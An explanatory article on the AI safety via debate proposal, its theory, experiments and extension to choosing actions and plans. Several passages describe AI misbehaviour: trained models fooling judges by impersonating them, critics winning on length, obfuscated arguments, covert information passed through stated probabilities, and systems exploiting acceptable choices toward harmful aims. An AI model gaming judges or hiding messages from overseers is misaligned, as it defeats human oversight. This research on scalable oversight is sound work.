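# AI Safety via Debate for Choices Among Actions

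## How the debate game works and why it was built for factual questions

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that honest argument would beat dishonest argument reliably enough for judges to supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

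"AI Safety via Debate" proposes the game for both questions and actions, and its first example is choosing a holiday destination. But its theorem and experiment both concern questions with a correct answer, as does most later work.

### Rewarding work that nobody can check

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or compare a model's outputs and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. If they approve a convincing mistake, training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.

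Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can do unaided. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and can recognise when others are done well even if they cannot perform them, such as a robot's backflip. For a third group of tasks, a person cannot even recognise a good answer, because it is too long to take in or its flaws are too subtle to spot. A second AI system could point out flaws, but its criticism may itself be mistaken, and then somebody has to find the flaw in the criticism. In debate, two opposing systems keep criticising each other's arguments until the judge has enough to decide. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that know or reason more than their supervisor.

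### The rules

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won. This decision is the verdict.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

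Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge an instruction like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters train by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, in which copies of one model play both sides and learn from winning and losing. After training, the user can ask a question and take the opening answer without holding a debate.

Under these rules, no debater has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters usually assign one side the wrong answer anyway, to see whether a dishonest debater can win. The reward is zero-sum because two debaters with a shared reward could agree on the same lie. Rewarding both for honesty would require a test for honesty, which designers don't have.

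The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing only their own), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They present this as an empirical claim that may be true for some judges and subjects and false for others.

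### How a dispute narrows

A liar is at a disadvantage because a false answer to a large question commits the liar to false answers to smaller ones. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, when there are 25. The judge does not want to test a hundred numbers, so Alice must split her claim into 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The judge checks only that 15 and 11 make 26. Bob knows that the upper half contains just 10 primes, so he challenges that half. Alice splits again, claiming 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob challenges the second range. After seven splits, Alice might be defending the claim that 95 is prime. The judge divides 95 by 5, and Alice loses. If she had said 25 and split it honestly, Bob would have found no range to challenge.

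The debate ends at a disputed claim that the judge can check directly, here whether 95 is prime. The judge's only other task is to add. A debate over the number of primes up to a billion would take only about thirty splits, since each one halves the range. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the debater who expects to win by arguing for the truth picks the path.

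A debate in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web article accompanying the paper, describes a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel, and the judge sees its true colour. Alice points to the cat's green eye. Bob answers that it is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below that spot. Eventually they disagree about a pixel that one of them can reveal. In informal play at OpenAI, the honest side tended to win. The game only works if the judge can eventually check a fact like this. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin.

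### The alternating formula and the PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues make the idea precise by replacing the judge with a fast algorithm *H*. It reads the question *q* and the debaters' moves, and outputs 1 if Alice has won and 0 if Bob has. If Alice makes one move and Bob none, she can win when

∃*x* : *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1,

that is, when there is a move *x* that the judge accepts. If Bob may reply, she needs more:

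∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

To be sure of winning, Alice needs a move *x* such that the judge *H* sides with her whatever reply *y* Bob makes. In a longer debate, she also needs a next move for each possible reply, and so on until *H* decides. A chess problem such as "White to play and mate in three" has the same form. In the example about prime numbers, Alice's moves are her counts, Bob's are his choices of range, and *H* does the additions and the final division.

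Each extra round of debate widens the set of questions the judge can settle. A judge working alone can answer only problems that a fast algorithm can solve, a class called P. A judge who checks one submitted solution can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question (no faster than some fixed power of it), the judge can settle problems in PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is perfect play in a Go game with a limited number of turns.

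Under the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a fast judging algorithm for which perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. This result depends on strong assumptions. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, the judge is an algorithm suited to the problem and never errs, and the problem has a definite yes-or-no answer. Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy for what human judges might achieve.

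Later theorists have studied both how much work debate requires and what it assumes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little of a debate. One debater writes out a computation, the other points to a single step as wrong, and the judge looks up that step. For a computation of *s* elementary logical operations, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. The result still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

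When debaters have realistic limits on computing, a dishonest one can offer an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, recover a guarantee for such debaters by restricting how they may break a claim down. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on it support it, and Alice states that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she cites. Bob can therefore probably catch her by checking a few of her cited papers at random. If she instead cites 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him win by pointing out that fragility. The guarantee covers only claims that can be broken down so that a few errors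 would not overturn them, and it treats human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the protocol can query but not compute.

### Results on questions with known answers

Experiments are needed to find out whether real judges do better with a debate. These experiments usually measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the correct answer. Experimenters can compute it only for questions whose answers they know.

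Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw six pixels of each picture. It identified the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater each declared a digit and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the pictures.

Debate experiments in natural language need a fairer baseline than an unaided judge, since any help from a better-informed system might raise the judge's accuracy. The standard baseline is consultancy, which researchers at New York University introduced in 2023. A single system argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge questions it. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, treats consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback, in which one model is trained to please one rater.

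*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read and quote the story, and software verified the quotations. The judge saw only the question and the arguments.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

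The AI judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Part of this gap arose because the judge believed the consultant too often, about 90% of the time according to Michael. A judge that always believes the consultant scores exactly 50%. A follow-up with a better-calibrated judge still found that accuracy rose with the debaters' skill.

These judges could not see the text, so debate could outperform other methods simply by passing on the relevant quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, each with 128 questions. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped when the judge lacked the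 text and made little or no difference on the other tasks. This second comparison matters more because Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy an easy baseline to beat, given that the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) removed that handicap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One system, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. In the debate condition, a critic is then free to agree or disagree. The judge labels the solution correct or incorrect, which could serve as a training reward. The study used 976 programming tasks, 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 (a test of abstract reasoning), and five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The score, macro-F1, averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

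| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, it cut the judges' rate of approving wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues argue that it helped only some pairings because the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of just reporting it. In the correct verdicts they reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% under debate. They acknowledge that five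 pairings are too few to establish a rule.

Their result on rebuttals fits poorly with the theory. In the PSPACE argument, every further exchange adds power. In the pairings where debate helped, however, the whole gain came from the critic's opening statement, and judges who saw no rebuttals reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time.

Those experiments measured verdicts but didn't train any model on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition mathematics and a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The critic needed a word limit because, in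 early runs without one, it won almost every debate through length alone.

Human judges have gained more consistently than AI ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the people started with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not rise after a consultancy. Even after the debate, it was only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

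### What a factual question supplies

Some researchers have deliberately confined debate to facts. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) sets out an agenda at New York University and the AI company Anthropic for getting reliable answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. The judge chooses between two answers, can decline to decide if neither side makes a complete case, and practises beforehand on questions with known answers. With human debaters, human judges using this setup reached 84% accuracy on the story questions, about ten points above consultancy. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early trial with AI systems in which a judge model's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as it trained on the correct answers alongside the debaters.

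Three assumptions are easy to grant when a question is factual. One is that a correct answer exists, which gives the honest debater something to defend and the experimenter something to score. Michael doubts that this assumption holds for questions about what someone should do, because people's values differ, what they ask for may not be what they want, and they may be wrong about what they want.

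Debate also assumes that a dispute can be narrowed to something the judge can check. For example, a count of primes can be split into smaller counts, and checking the smallest takes one division. Irving and colleagues were less sure that this works for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence at once.

Even when a dispute does narrow, the judge must make the final check, and the method assumes that this check gives the right answer. A judge can confirm a pixel or a factor of 95 regardless of which answer they prefer. OpenAI left debates over value-laden questions, where the judge's own biases matter, for later experiments.

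## Turning a choice among actions into a debate

Irving and colleagues wrote in their 2018 abstract that a debate could begin with "a question or proposed action". The action takes the place of the answer, as in their example about where to go on holiday. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving suggested that a person, a company or the whole world could ask the debaters "What should we do?" He expected a good debate on that question to get into ethics and strategy.

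### The holiday example

Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further objection, she resigns and Bob wins.

The judge's view changes with each statement, so an early verdict would be unreliable. After two statements Bali seems obviously right, because the judge has forgotten about the passport. After three, Alaska seems right, because the judge doesn't know about the expedited service. The debate therefore continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

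The debaters leave out most of what a traveller might want to know, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. They follow one line of argument, and a debater who abandons it loses. If Alice responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should win, because he has already named somewhere better than Alaska.

This debate ends with how long an expedited passport takes, which the judge can look up. The rest of the decision depends on the judge's preference for warm places, which neither debater questions. If Alice had argued that the traveller should care more about wildlife than warmth, the judge would have had no fact to look up.

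In an online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, a commenter asked why Alice would mention the passport if she knew that Bob had a good reply. Irving agreed that the example was too simple and suggested replacing its counterarguments with more realistic ones. The commenter added that if honesty is the best strategy, both debaters will probably propose the same destination. Irving answered that the rest of the debate doesn't matter if they agree on the right answer. He was more concerned about whether debaters might also agree on a slightly wrong answer.

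### When two statements are enough

If the judge can rank any pair of destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one. Write *H*(*x*, *y*) = 1 when the judge considers Alice's destination *x* at least as good as Bob's destination *y*. To be sure of winning, Alice needs an *x* for which

∀*y* : *H*(*x*, *y*) = 1,

which means a destination that no rival beats. If she names anywhere else, Bob can name the best destination and win. Given a thousand destinations, the judge compares only one pair, whereas a knockout tournament would take 999 comparisons. The debaters do the searching.

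This saving depends on the demanding condition that the judge's preferences don't run in a circle. If the judge prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii and Hawaii to Alaska, Bob can beat whatever Alice says, and the verdict depends only on who spoke second. The judge must also be able to compare the options, though Irving and colleagues allow Alice to argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare.

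The judge must also compare the destinations correctly. Only the 999 comparisons that involve the best destination need to be right, out of 499,500 possible pairs. But nobody knows in advance which comparisons those are, and the debaters choose the pair. If the judge overrates one destination, perhaps because its photos are attractive, both debaters will learn to propose it.

Further statements can correct a mistaken first impression, as the passport argument does. But as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Using several judges may help. In the factual experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no form of group judging significantly helped AI judges.

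### Rewarding a plan before anyone tries it

A developer could instead try each plan and reward the system that proposed the more successful one. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is often impractical. Suppose someone asks for the best way to ensure a healthy climate in 100 years. Testing the answer would take a century, and following bad advice for that long could do great damage.

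Everitt and colleagues describe debate as a contest between two systems over "the best course of action" and draw it as a causal influence diagram. In such a diagram, points represent decisions, events and rewards, and arrows show which of them influence which. Here, the user's question leads to the systems' statements, the statements lead to the user's judgement, and the judgement determines both systems' rewards. The climate in 100 years is not in this chain, so the developer can reward the systems immediately. They acknowledge, however, that the winning answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

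Developers can set up such a contest in several ways, which differ in what the judge has to decide.

| Design | What goes in | What the judge decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival plans | A goal and one plan from each debater | Which plan is better | The winning plan |
| Plan and critic | One plan and a criticism of it | Whether the plan is good enough | Approval or rejection |
| Partly revealed plans | Two complete plans, too long to read | Which is better, given the passages the debaters show | The whole of the winning plan |
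| A debate for each action | The situation, the history so far and possible next actions | Which action to take now | One action, followed by a new debate |
| Open agency | A goal, a budget and plans from several planners | Which plan to adopt, with help from critics | A plan that other systems carry out in stages |

### Rival plans, or one plan and a critic

When two debaters propose rival plans, the judge can compare them. A judge who hears only one plan and a critic's objections has to supply a standard. The experiments that used this design took correctness as the standard. In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the mathematics judge decided whether the final answer was right, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A plan has no final answer that a judge could assess separately from the reasoning, so the developer has to replace "correct" with something like "good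 enough to carry out", and the judge has to apply that threshold consistently across plans.

The critic's reward is also a bigger problem for plans than for maths problems. Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for eight votes on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In one version they told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws, but the critic still earned more when the judge rejected a solution. To attack a correct solution to a maths problem, the critic has to invent a flaw, but almost every plan has real drawbacks, so the critic can attack a good plan without saying anything false.

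A critic that is free to agree, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, can at least endorse a sound plan. But whichever side the critic takes, a judge who hears arguments about only one plan doesn't learn what the alternatives are. The judge might approve a decent plan when a much better one exists, or reject an expensive plan when every alternative costs more.

### Plans too long to read

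For plans that run to hundreds of pages, Irving and colleagues suggest that each debater write a complete answer at the start and then show the judge small parts of either answer. If one debater's answer would be harmful to read or use, the other can warn the judge while most of it is still hidden.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gave the example of two debaters who each write a book on metaethics, the study of the nature of moral claims. If one debater buries a malicious argument in the middle of a 300-page book, the other can win by pointing to that passage, so the best opening move is to write the better book. One debate is enough for the whole book, whereas debating each of its 100,000 words separately would take an absurd amount of work.

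This works best when each of a plan's faults is confined to one place. The commenter in the online discussion argued that short debates favour answers with short justifications. If the debaters have to write a computer program, for example, they can show in a few sentences that it is small or fast, but explaining why it is well designed may take much longer. They would then learn to write small, fast programs, even if the judge cared more about good design. Irving replied that one could also call this a "bias towards answers that we can be confident of".

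The commenter's concern seems especially serious for plans, because much of a plan's merit depends on how its parts fit together. Longer statements would help, but Kenton and colleagues found that their critic needed a word limit, even though the limit prevented more detailed arguments.

### A debate for each action

An agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions, often can't choose its second action until it has seen the result of its first. Irving and colleagues therefore propose a separate debate for each action. Irving explained in the interview that the debaters receive the history so far and argue about what to do next. The agent then takes the winning action. As with questions, a trained agent can skip the debate and take the first action a debater proposes.

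Irving had in mind slower tasks, where a user could spend a minute on the system's internal debates before accepting an answer. He didn't expect people to use the full process for tasks that need very fast decisions, such as driving.

*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) applies this kind of debate to treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, one debater defends the treatment chosen by the system being trained, and the other defends the treatment chosen by a baseline policy, a fixed rule that gives an action for each situation. Each patient's state has 44 features, and the debaters take turns revealing them, up to a small fixed number. The judge, a model trained on recorded preferences between treatments, sees only the revealed features and decides which treatment they justify better.

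*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The company sends the agent a question, and the agent works on it in an isolated data centre for about 12 hours, which would replace one or two weeks of human work. For each of the agent's actions, the debaters debate the question "is this the right next action for answering this research question?" The developers regularly retrain the agent on the verdicts. The finished research paper then goes through several more debates, and the company uses it only if it passes all of them.

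Buhl and colleagues designed this scheme for a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only limited damage before developers correct the system. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements. The debaters argue about whether an action helps to answer the research question, which is close to a factual matter, rather than whether the question is worth answering.

### Separate planners and critics

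In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposes dividing planning and action among many AI systems. This differs from the usual picture of advanced AI, in which one agent forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out. In an open agency, people give a goal to several planning systems, which produce a variety of plans. Other systems compare and criticise the plans to help people choose one. A third group of systems carries out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, while monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan.

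Drexler gives travel planning as an everyday example. One system can suggest trips, another can comment on them, and the system that acts only has to make the reservations. The planning systems must write their plans in a form that other systems can follow, which also gives people something to inspect. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

The division is between roles, so one powerful model could fill several of them. Unlike in debate, the critics do not have to be opponents in a zero-sum game. Drexler describes the roles but does not specify how to reward the systems that fill them. Critics could use a debate to help people choose a plan, and the rules of the debate would then determine the rewards.

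Commenters on Drexler's proposal doubted that an open agency would be fast enough to defend against a hostile AI system. One argued that even mostly trustworthy components would compete for larger budgets, and that this pressure could pull the whole organisation away from its purpose. The same commenter thought that debate puts less of this pressure on the system and examines it more closely. Another replied that automated evaluators could speed up the process by doing much of the checking. But this brings back the problem of judging the evaluators.

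### Why doing nothing must be an option

A verdict between two plans shows only which one the judge prefers. Suppose plan A would leave people worse off by 5 units and plan B by 20. A good judge will choose A, but carrying it out will still do harm, while doing nothing would have left people no worse off.

If the debaters can propose anything, Bob can answer plan A with "do nothing" and win. He can't if the question assumes that action is necessary, as in "Which of these two dams should we build?", or if the developer assigns each debater a plan. The developer should therefore include doing nothing among the options. If each action gets its own debate, doing nothing has to be an option at every step. The debaters also need to debate the consequences of doing nothing, since inaction can be very harmful, as when a patient with sepsis is left untreated.

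The sepsis system shows how little information a comparative verdict contains. Let *J*(*a*) be the judge's score for action *a*, given the revealed features, and let *b* be the baseline policy's action. The verdict, from the point of view of the debater defending *a*, is

- +1 if *J*(*a*) > *J*(*b*),
- 0 if *J*(*a*) = *J*(*b*),
- −1 if *J*(*a*) < *J*(*b*).

A narrow win and an overwhelming one both count as +1. A win shows only that the action was easier to justify than the baseline's, so a bad baseline would make winning easy. Sukovic and Radanovic therefore require the baseline policy to perform well, though it need not be perfect.

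The scores themselves can't show whether an action is acceptable, because the judge learned them from comparisons. Sukovic and Radanovic use a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, for the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^*J*(*a*) / (e^*J*(*a*) + e^*J*(*b*)).

This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give a 73% chance of preferring the first action, and so do scores of −7 and −8. The comparisons therefore don't identify the score at which an action becomes harmful. If doing nothing is one of the actions compared, the judge considers any action with a higher score better than inaction.

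### When an action's value depends on what follows

Debating one action at a time raises another difficulty. Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. Action A yields 10 if the agent follows it up well and 0 if it doesn't. Action B yields 6 whatever happens next. If *p* is the probability of a good follow-up, A is worth 10*p* on average, so it is better than B only when

10*p* > 6, or *p* > 0.6.

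Alice and Bob could agree on everything about the present situation and still disagree about which action is better, because they predict different future behaviour from the agent. If *p* is 0.8, A is worth 8 and Alice is right to recommend it. If *p* is 0.5, A is worth 5 and the agent should choose B. The judge therefore has to assess the agent's future behaviour as well as the two actions.

The threshold is harder to reach when the follow-up takes several steps. Suppose A succeeds only if the agent gets three further actions right, with the same chance of success on each. The agent then needs to get each action right more than about 84% of the time, since 0.84 cubed is roughly 0.6. At 80% per action, its chance of getting all three right is only 51%, so B is the better choice.

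"Which action is best?" is therefore ambiguous. Sukovic and Radanovic define the ideal value of an action as

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = max over π of E[return | *s*, *a*, π],

where *s* is the current situation, π is the policy that the agent follows afterwards, and E is an average over what might happen. The maximum means that the definition assumes the best possible follow-up. On this definition, A is worth 10 and always beats B. For an agent that makes mistakes, the judge should instead consider the policy that the agent will actually follow.

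Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, found that AI models often neglect later steps when choosing an action. They tested six models in a simulated household, with tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. An agent standing at the table with a cold mug can put it down at once, which looks like progress, but it needs to heat the mug first. In 116 such situations, one model, JEV, gave the easier step a probability of 63.8% and the necessary step only 14.6%. When the researchers removed the easier step from the goal, the probability of the necessary step rose to 77.6%, so JEV could identify the right action but favored the easier one when the goal included both.

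The models rated useful actions higher when given the steps that followed. JEV rated the first actions of successful attempts at 0.41 on average when given only the steps so far, and at 0.59 when given the whole attempt. All six models improved in the same way. A judge choosing an agent's next action can't see the later steps, so the debaters would have to describe them.

It isn't clear how much such descriptions would help. When Liu and colleagues reminded the models that some steps might depend on others, success rates changed by −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. Adding a worked example about a mug raised one model's success rate from 41.7% to 58.3%, but lowered another's from 89.7% to 85.3%. A debater would probably have to spell out the particular sequence of steps. The study did not use debates. Three of the models also had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a more capable judge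 might do better.

Developers can avoid part of the problem in training by holding the debates after the agent has finished. The scores then depend on what the judge is asked. When the researchers asked JEV whether each action had helped, with the whole attempt visible, it scored actions that achieved part of the goal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When they asked whether the task would succeed, the difference was only 0.05, because every action in an attempt leads to the same outcome.

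During a task, the debaters could instead argue about whole plans that include the steps after each action. The judge would then compare "A, followed by these three steps" with B. But the agent may have to depart from the plan when something unexpected happens, and the earlier verdict doesn't cover what it does next.

Buhl and colleagues warn that debates about single actions may miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together. *Unexploitable search* describes a related danger in tasks such as coding, where many solutions are acceptable. Over time, a system with harmful aims could choose among these solutions in a way that serves those aims, even though each choice would pass a debate about whether it is acceptable. As a remedy, the paper proposes another zero-sum game, designed so that at equilibrium the system does not exploit this freedom.

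## Debating consequences that are uncertain

A judge comparing two actions has to know what each would lead to, and that usually depends on chance. A new dam might stand for a century or fail in its first flood. Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 how debaters could check a long chain of consequences, but their method works only if each step follows from the last with certainty.

### Halving a simulation

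Suppose Alice claims to know the water level in a reservoir 1,024 days from now. The judge can work out how the level changes from one day to the next, but not for a thousand days in a row. Irving and colleagues have Alice state the final level and the level on day 512. If her final level is wrong, at least one half of the period must contain an error. Bob picks a half that does. Alice then states the level at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again.

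After ten rounds, the debaters are arguing about a single day, which the judge can check. They counted primes the same way, except that they divided a range of numbers instead of a period of time. The method relies on each day's level determining the next day's level. If Alice names the wrong next level, the judge can see her error.

### How a debater can choose the luck

Suppose a plan succeeds only if ten tosses of a fair coin all come up heads. Alice says that they will and lists ten heads. Bob can dispute any toss, but the judge will find nothing wrong with it, since a fair coin lands heads half the time. Disputing a single toss therefore doesn't reveal that the whole sequence has a probability of only (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

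A debater defending a risky plan could do the same with the weather, prices or other people's reactions by telling a story in which each event is plausible and everything goes well.

Irving and colleagues considered several remedies but left the problem open. The question could include a list of random numbers that settles every toss in advance, which would make the simulation deterministic again. But the debaters would have to learn how each number affects the result, which the researchers thought was probably beyond realistic systems, especially in chaotic environments. Bob could instead point to a quantity that behaves implausibly. That is easy with ten heads out of ten, but the researchers doubted that every misleading story contains such a quantity. Finally, Bob could describe another plausible future in which the plan fails. This would show that one imagined future can't settle the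 question, but a dishonest debater could give the same reply when the imagined future is typical.

### Taking the luck away from the debaters

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed this problem with a debate in which one debater, Alice, states the probability of each event instead of its outcome, and neither debater controls what happens next.

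The debate is about a procedure, written in ordinary language, that ends in yes or no. Some of its steps consult the oracle, which here includes search results and sensor readings as well as human judgement. The oracle may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Alice claims that the procedure ends in yes with a probability of at least two-thirds, and Bob disputes this. Each step of the procedure gets its own round:

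1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out as 1 rather than 0, given the results so far.
2. A separate copy of each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If this total is no larger than Alice's probability, the step comes out as 1. Otherwise it comes out as 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate and challenge Alice's probability.
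5. If he does, the judge samples the disputed step many times. Alice wins if the share of 1s is close enough to her figure, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Bob never challenges, the result of the last step decides the debate.

As long as one debater picks at random, the total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other picks. The numbers have to come from separate copies because a debater who knew the other number could choose its own to get the total it wanted.

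In the coin example, an accurate Alice gives each toss a 50% chance of heads and gets ten heads once in 1,024 debates. If she says 90%, her chance of ten heads rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But Bob can challenge any toss. The judge then tosses the coin many times, sees heads about half the time, and Alice loses.

If Alice's claim is true, she can win at least three-fifths of the time by playing honestly. If the true probability of yes is below one-third, an honest Bob can keep her from winning more than two-fifths of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap. An honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. But Alice has to carry out the whole procedure in steps that people could check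 if they had enough time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step of the procedure excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out a study and states a 75% probability that a person would call it flawed. If Bob challenges her, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them call it flawed.

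In an extended version, Alice also writes the research plan and justifies each part of it, and Bob can challenge her justifications. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that problems of this kind, where an AI system proposes a plan and argues that it will work, are arguably the most important for safety.

### How small errors add up

Sampling gives only an estimate, so the judge has to accept probabilities that are slightly wrong. Over a long procedure, these slight errors could add up to a large one. The guarantee therefore requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the final result can change when the oracle's answers change a little. Let *O* and *O*′ be two oracles whose probabilities never differ by more than ε. The procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if

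|P(yes with *O*) − P(yes with *O*′)| < *K*ε.

When the result depends on one uncertain judgement, *K* is about 1, so an error of one percentage point shifts the result by about one point. *K* is larger when many things have to go right. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each step is practically certain to succeed. Lowering each step's chance to 99% lowers the plan's chance to about 90%, so *K* is about 10. In general, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, up to a constant factor.

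The number of samples the judge needs grows with the square of *K*. In the proof, it is 192 × *d*² × log 100, where *d* is 150*K*, rounded up. For *K* = 1, this gives

192 × 150² × log 100 = 4,320,000 × log 100.

The judge needs about 19.9 million samples with the natural logarithm, which the proof uses. A base-2 logarithm would give 28.7 million. For *K* = 10, the judge needs a hundred times as many samples.

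These figures come from constants chosen for a proof and aren't estimates of what a working system would need. A version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, uses different constants. The usual normal approximation gives about 1.9 million samples for the same precision. A judge who accepted being within five percentage points 95% of the time would need only about 400 samples, but the theorem would no longer apply.

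The margin of error also lets debaters pass the judge information about something outside the question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can do this by slightly adjusting its stated probabilities without changing the verdict. Each round carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking several rounds together for errors that are consistently in the same direction, which reduces how much a debater can pass this way but doesn't prevent it.

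### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out every step, as the 2023 protocol requires, may be impractical for a large plan. Halving avoids this because the debaters expand only the part they disagree about. But Bob then has to know which half contains the error.

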